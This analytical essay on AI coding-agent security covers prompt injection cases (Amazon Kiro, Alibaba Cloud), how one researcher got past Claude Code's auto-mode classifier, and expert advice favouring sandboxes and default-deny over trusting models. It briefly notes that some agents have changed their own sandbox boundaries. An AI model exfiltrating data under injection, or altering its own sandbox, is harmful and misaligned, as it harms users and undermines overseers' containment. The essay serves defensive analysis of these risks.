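Other cases did involve injection but were far from disastrous. *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported in August that malicious project files could make Amazon's coding agent leak sensitive data. In December, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts designed to obtain data from users' computers. The company said this was part of its anti-abuse measures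 and that it would stop. Deployers therefore can't assume that injections come only from criminals.

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July could count as a "Challenger disaster" in a loose sense. They don't fit Rehberger's explanation well, though, because a misunderstanding caused them rather than growing complacency about prompt injection.

A year without the disaster Rehberger predicted is only weak evidence against his argument. Models and safeguards may have become good enough to prevent it, or deployers may have grown careless without an attacker yet taking advantage. If he is right, we would expect calm until the accident, so only many calm years, or direct evidence about deployers' behaviour, would count strongly against his argument.

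### The dispute over auto mode

Willison views auto mode more favourably than his forecast might suggest. When Anthropic introduced it in March, Willison (2026) was unconvinced by AI-based protections because they behave unpredictably. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on file access and network connections. In August, after Anthropic published its experiment on human review, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent evidence about prompt injection.

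So he is content to let auto mode replace most confirmation prompts, but not the sandbox. Anthropic's evidence is much stronger for replacing the prompts than for replacing the sandbox, because the experiment compared auto mode with human reviewers, not with isolation.

Later in August, Rehberger got past auto mode on Opus 5 in most of a small number of test runs. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that this doesn't invalidate Trajectory Labs' result of no successes in 720 attempts, because those tests didn't include Rehberger's attack. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

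Willison (2026) agreed with Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. He later accepted a reader's point that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction. Training a model to ignore planted instructions may not help against an attack that doesn't use them, while a sandbox would limit the damage from either kind of attack.

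Crosley writes that Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and called auto mode a convenience feature, with operating-system isolation and control of network traffic as the real boundary. But Crosley is relaying Rehberger's account, and Rehberger recommends the same measures, so the point about the boundary may be his rather than Anthropic's.

Anthropic's documentation supports only part of the reported reply. Anthropic describes the classifier as a control on individual actions, "not an isolation boundary", but doesn't require isolation with auto mode. So Anthropic and Willison agree on what auto mode is but disagree on whether people should use it without a sandbox.

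Anthropic had sounded closer to Willison in May, when it advised developers to design the containment first and then work on the model's behaviour. It also explained that auto mode is for cases where isolation isn't available and the model's defences have to compensate. This is a reasonable purpose, but once auto mode is the default, it will also cover users who could have used a sandbox.

In August, Anthropic advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The advice didn't mention sandboxes, even though the same announcement reported that reviewers had rarely caught dangerous commands.

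Anthropic tightened auto mode in early September. According to Crosley, the classifier no longer automatically approves certain actions, such as fetching cloud credentials, unless the user's settings mark them as expected. Users can also forbid the agent to read files outside its working folders. Crosley advises keeping auto mode on and adding isolation, since turning it off would bring back the permission prompts that people approve without reading.

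One problem with sandboxes, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Crosley quotes, is that an agent that needs outside information must have an opening in its sandbox, and something has to check what passes through. There is usually too much traffic for a person to read, so another model will have to check it. Green was writing mainly about the sandboxes that AI companies use during training, but his point also applies to a deployed agent that must search the web or answer email.

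### What guidance leaves to the model

Most official and professional guidance is closer to Willison's position than to Anthropic's documentation. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, write in a paper for companies that run agents that "the model is never the control." They want ordinary software to enforce the limits, as Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* explains. If an employee can't open a payroll record in the company's system, the agent working for that employee shouldn't be able to open it either. The software should remove the record before any data reaches the model, so that nobody has to rely on the model to keep it secret.

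Rittenhouse and Johnson consider default-deny the most important measure, meaning that software checks each use of a tool and refuses anything the company hasn't expressly allowed. However, they would still rely on automated judgement for low-impact actions, letting them run unattended when a confidence score is high. They would send high-impact actions to a person whatever the score, a safeguard that depends on that person paying attention.

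Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher and OWASP contributor, also argues for limiting what a fooled agent can do. But he warns that familiar limits can fail when the user is an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. Lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier, and some agents have changed the boundaries of their own sandboxes. He adds that attacks have succeeded against agents with only two of the three abilities in the lethal trifecta, so following Meta's Rule of Two doesn't guarantee safety.

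Fogel recommends fast monitoring, automatic containment and short-lived credentials until models and the software around them can reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted content. He therefore leaves open the possibility that better models will eventually provide more of the protection.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of prompt injection, because they may never be able to eliminate it. Training can help with the likelihood, and isolation mainly with the impact. The centre also contributed to guidance from six government agencies, led by Australia's, on adopting AI agents. Anthropic refers readers to that guidance and to a project on agent identity and authorisation at NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's project covers how to establish which agent is acting and what it may access, which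 a company needs to know however robust its model is.

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier suspects that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. For a drive-through restaurant, he would choose fast and secure. He would limit the agent's work by training it only on food orders, and have it pass everything else to a manager.

These experts agree that deployers shouldn't rely on the model alone, but most don't blame robust models for missing safeguards. Fogel says most organisations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them. Anthropic points to the work it takes to configure a sandbox. Rehberger does blame excessive trust in models, but he wrote his essay before most of the improvements in resistance that now worry critics.

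### Whether advice changes practice

The available figures suggest that practice lags well behind advice. Rittenhouse and Johnson's paper cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that 80% of organisations have adopted AI but only 10% have AI governance. But governance covers much more than isolation, and the figures don't show whether the organisations without it had read any guidance.

Anthropic tells Claude Code users always to isolate sessions that bypass the permission checks. As of June, a quarter of interactive sessions started with those checks bypassed, but Anthropic hasn't reported how many of those were isolated. Its users may have mostly been following the advice, or many may have given up both human confirmation and isolation before Opus 5 came out.

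Public demonstrations seem to change products more reliably than private warnings. According to PromptArmor, Rehberger reported the gap before it affected Cowork, but Anthropic closed it only after PromptArmor showed publicly how files could leak. This is only one case, and Anthropic may already have been working on a fix.

Default settings can protect people who never read security advice. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it changed how new sessions worked without persuading each user. The sandbox that Willison wants could spread the same way if it didn't interrupt so much ordinary work that people turned it off.
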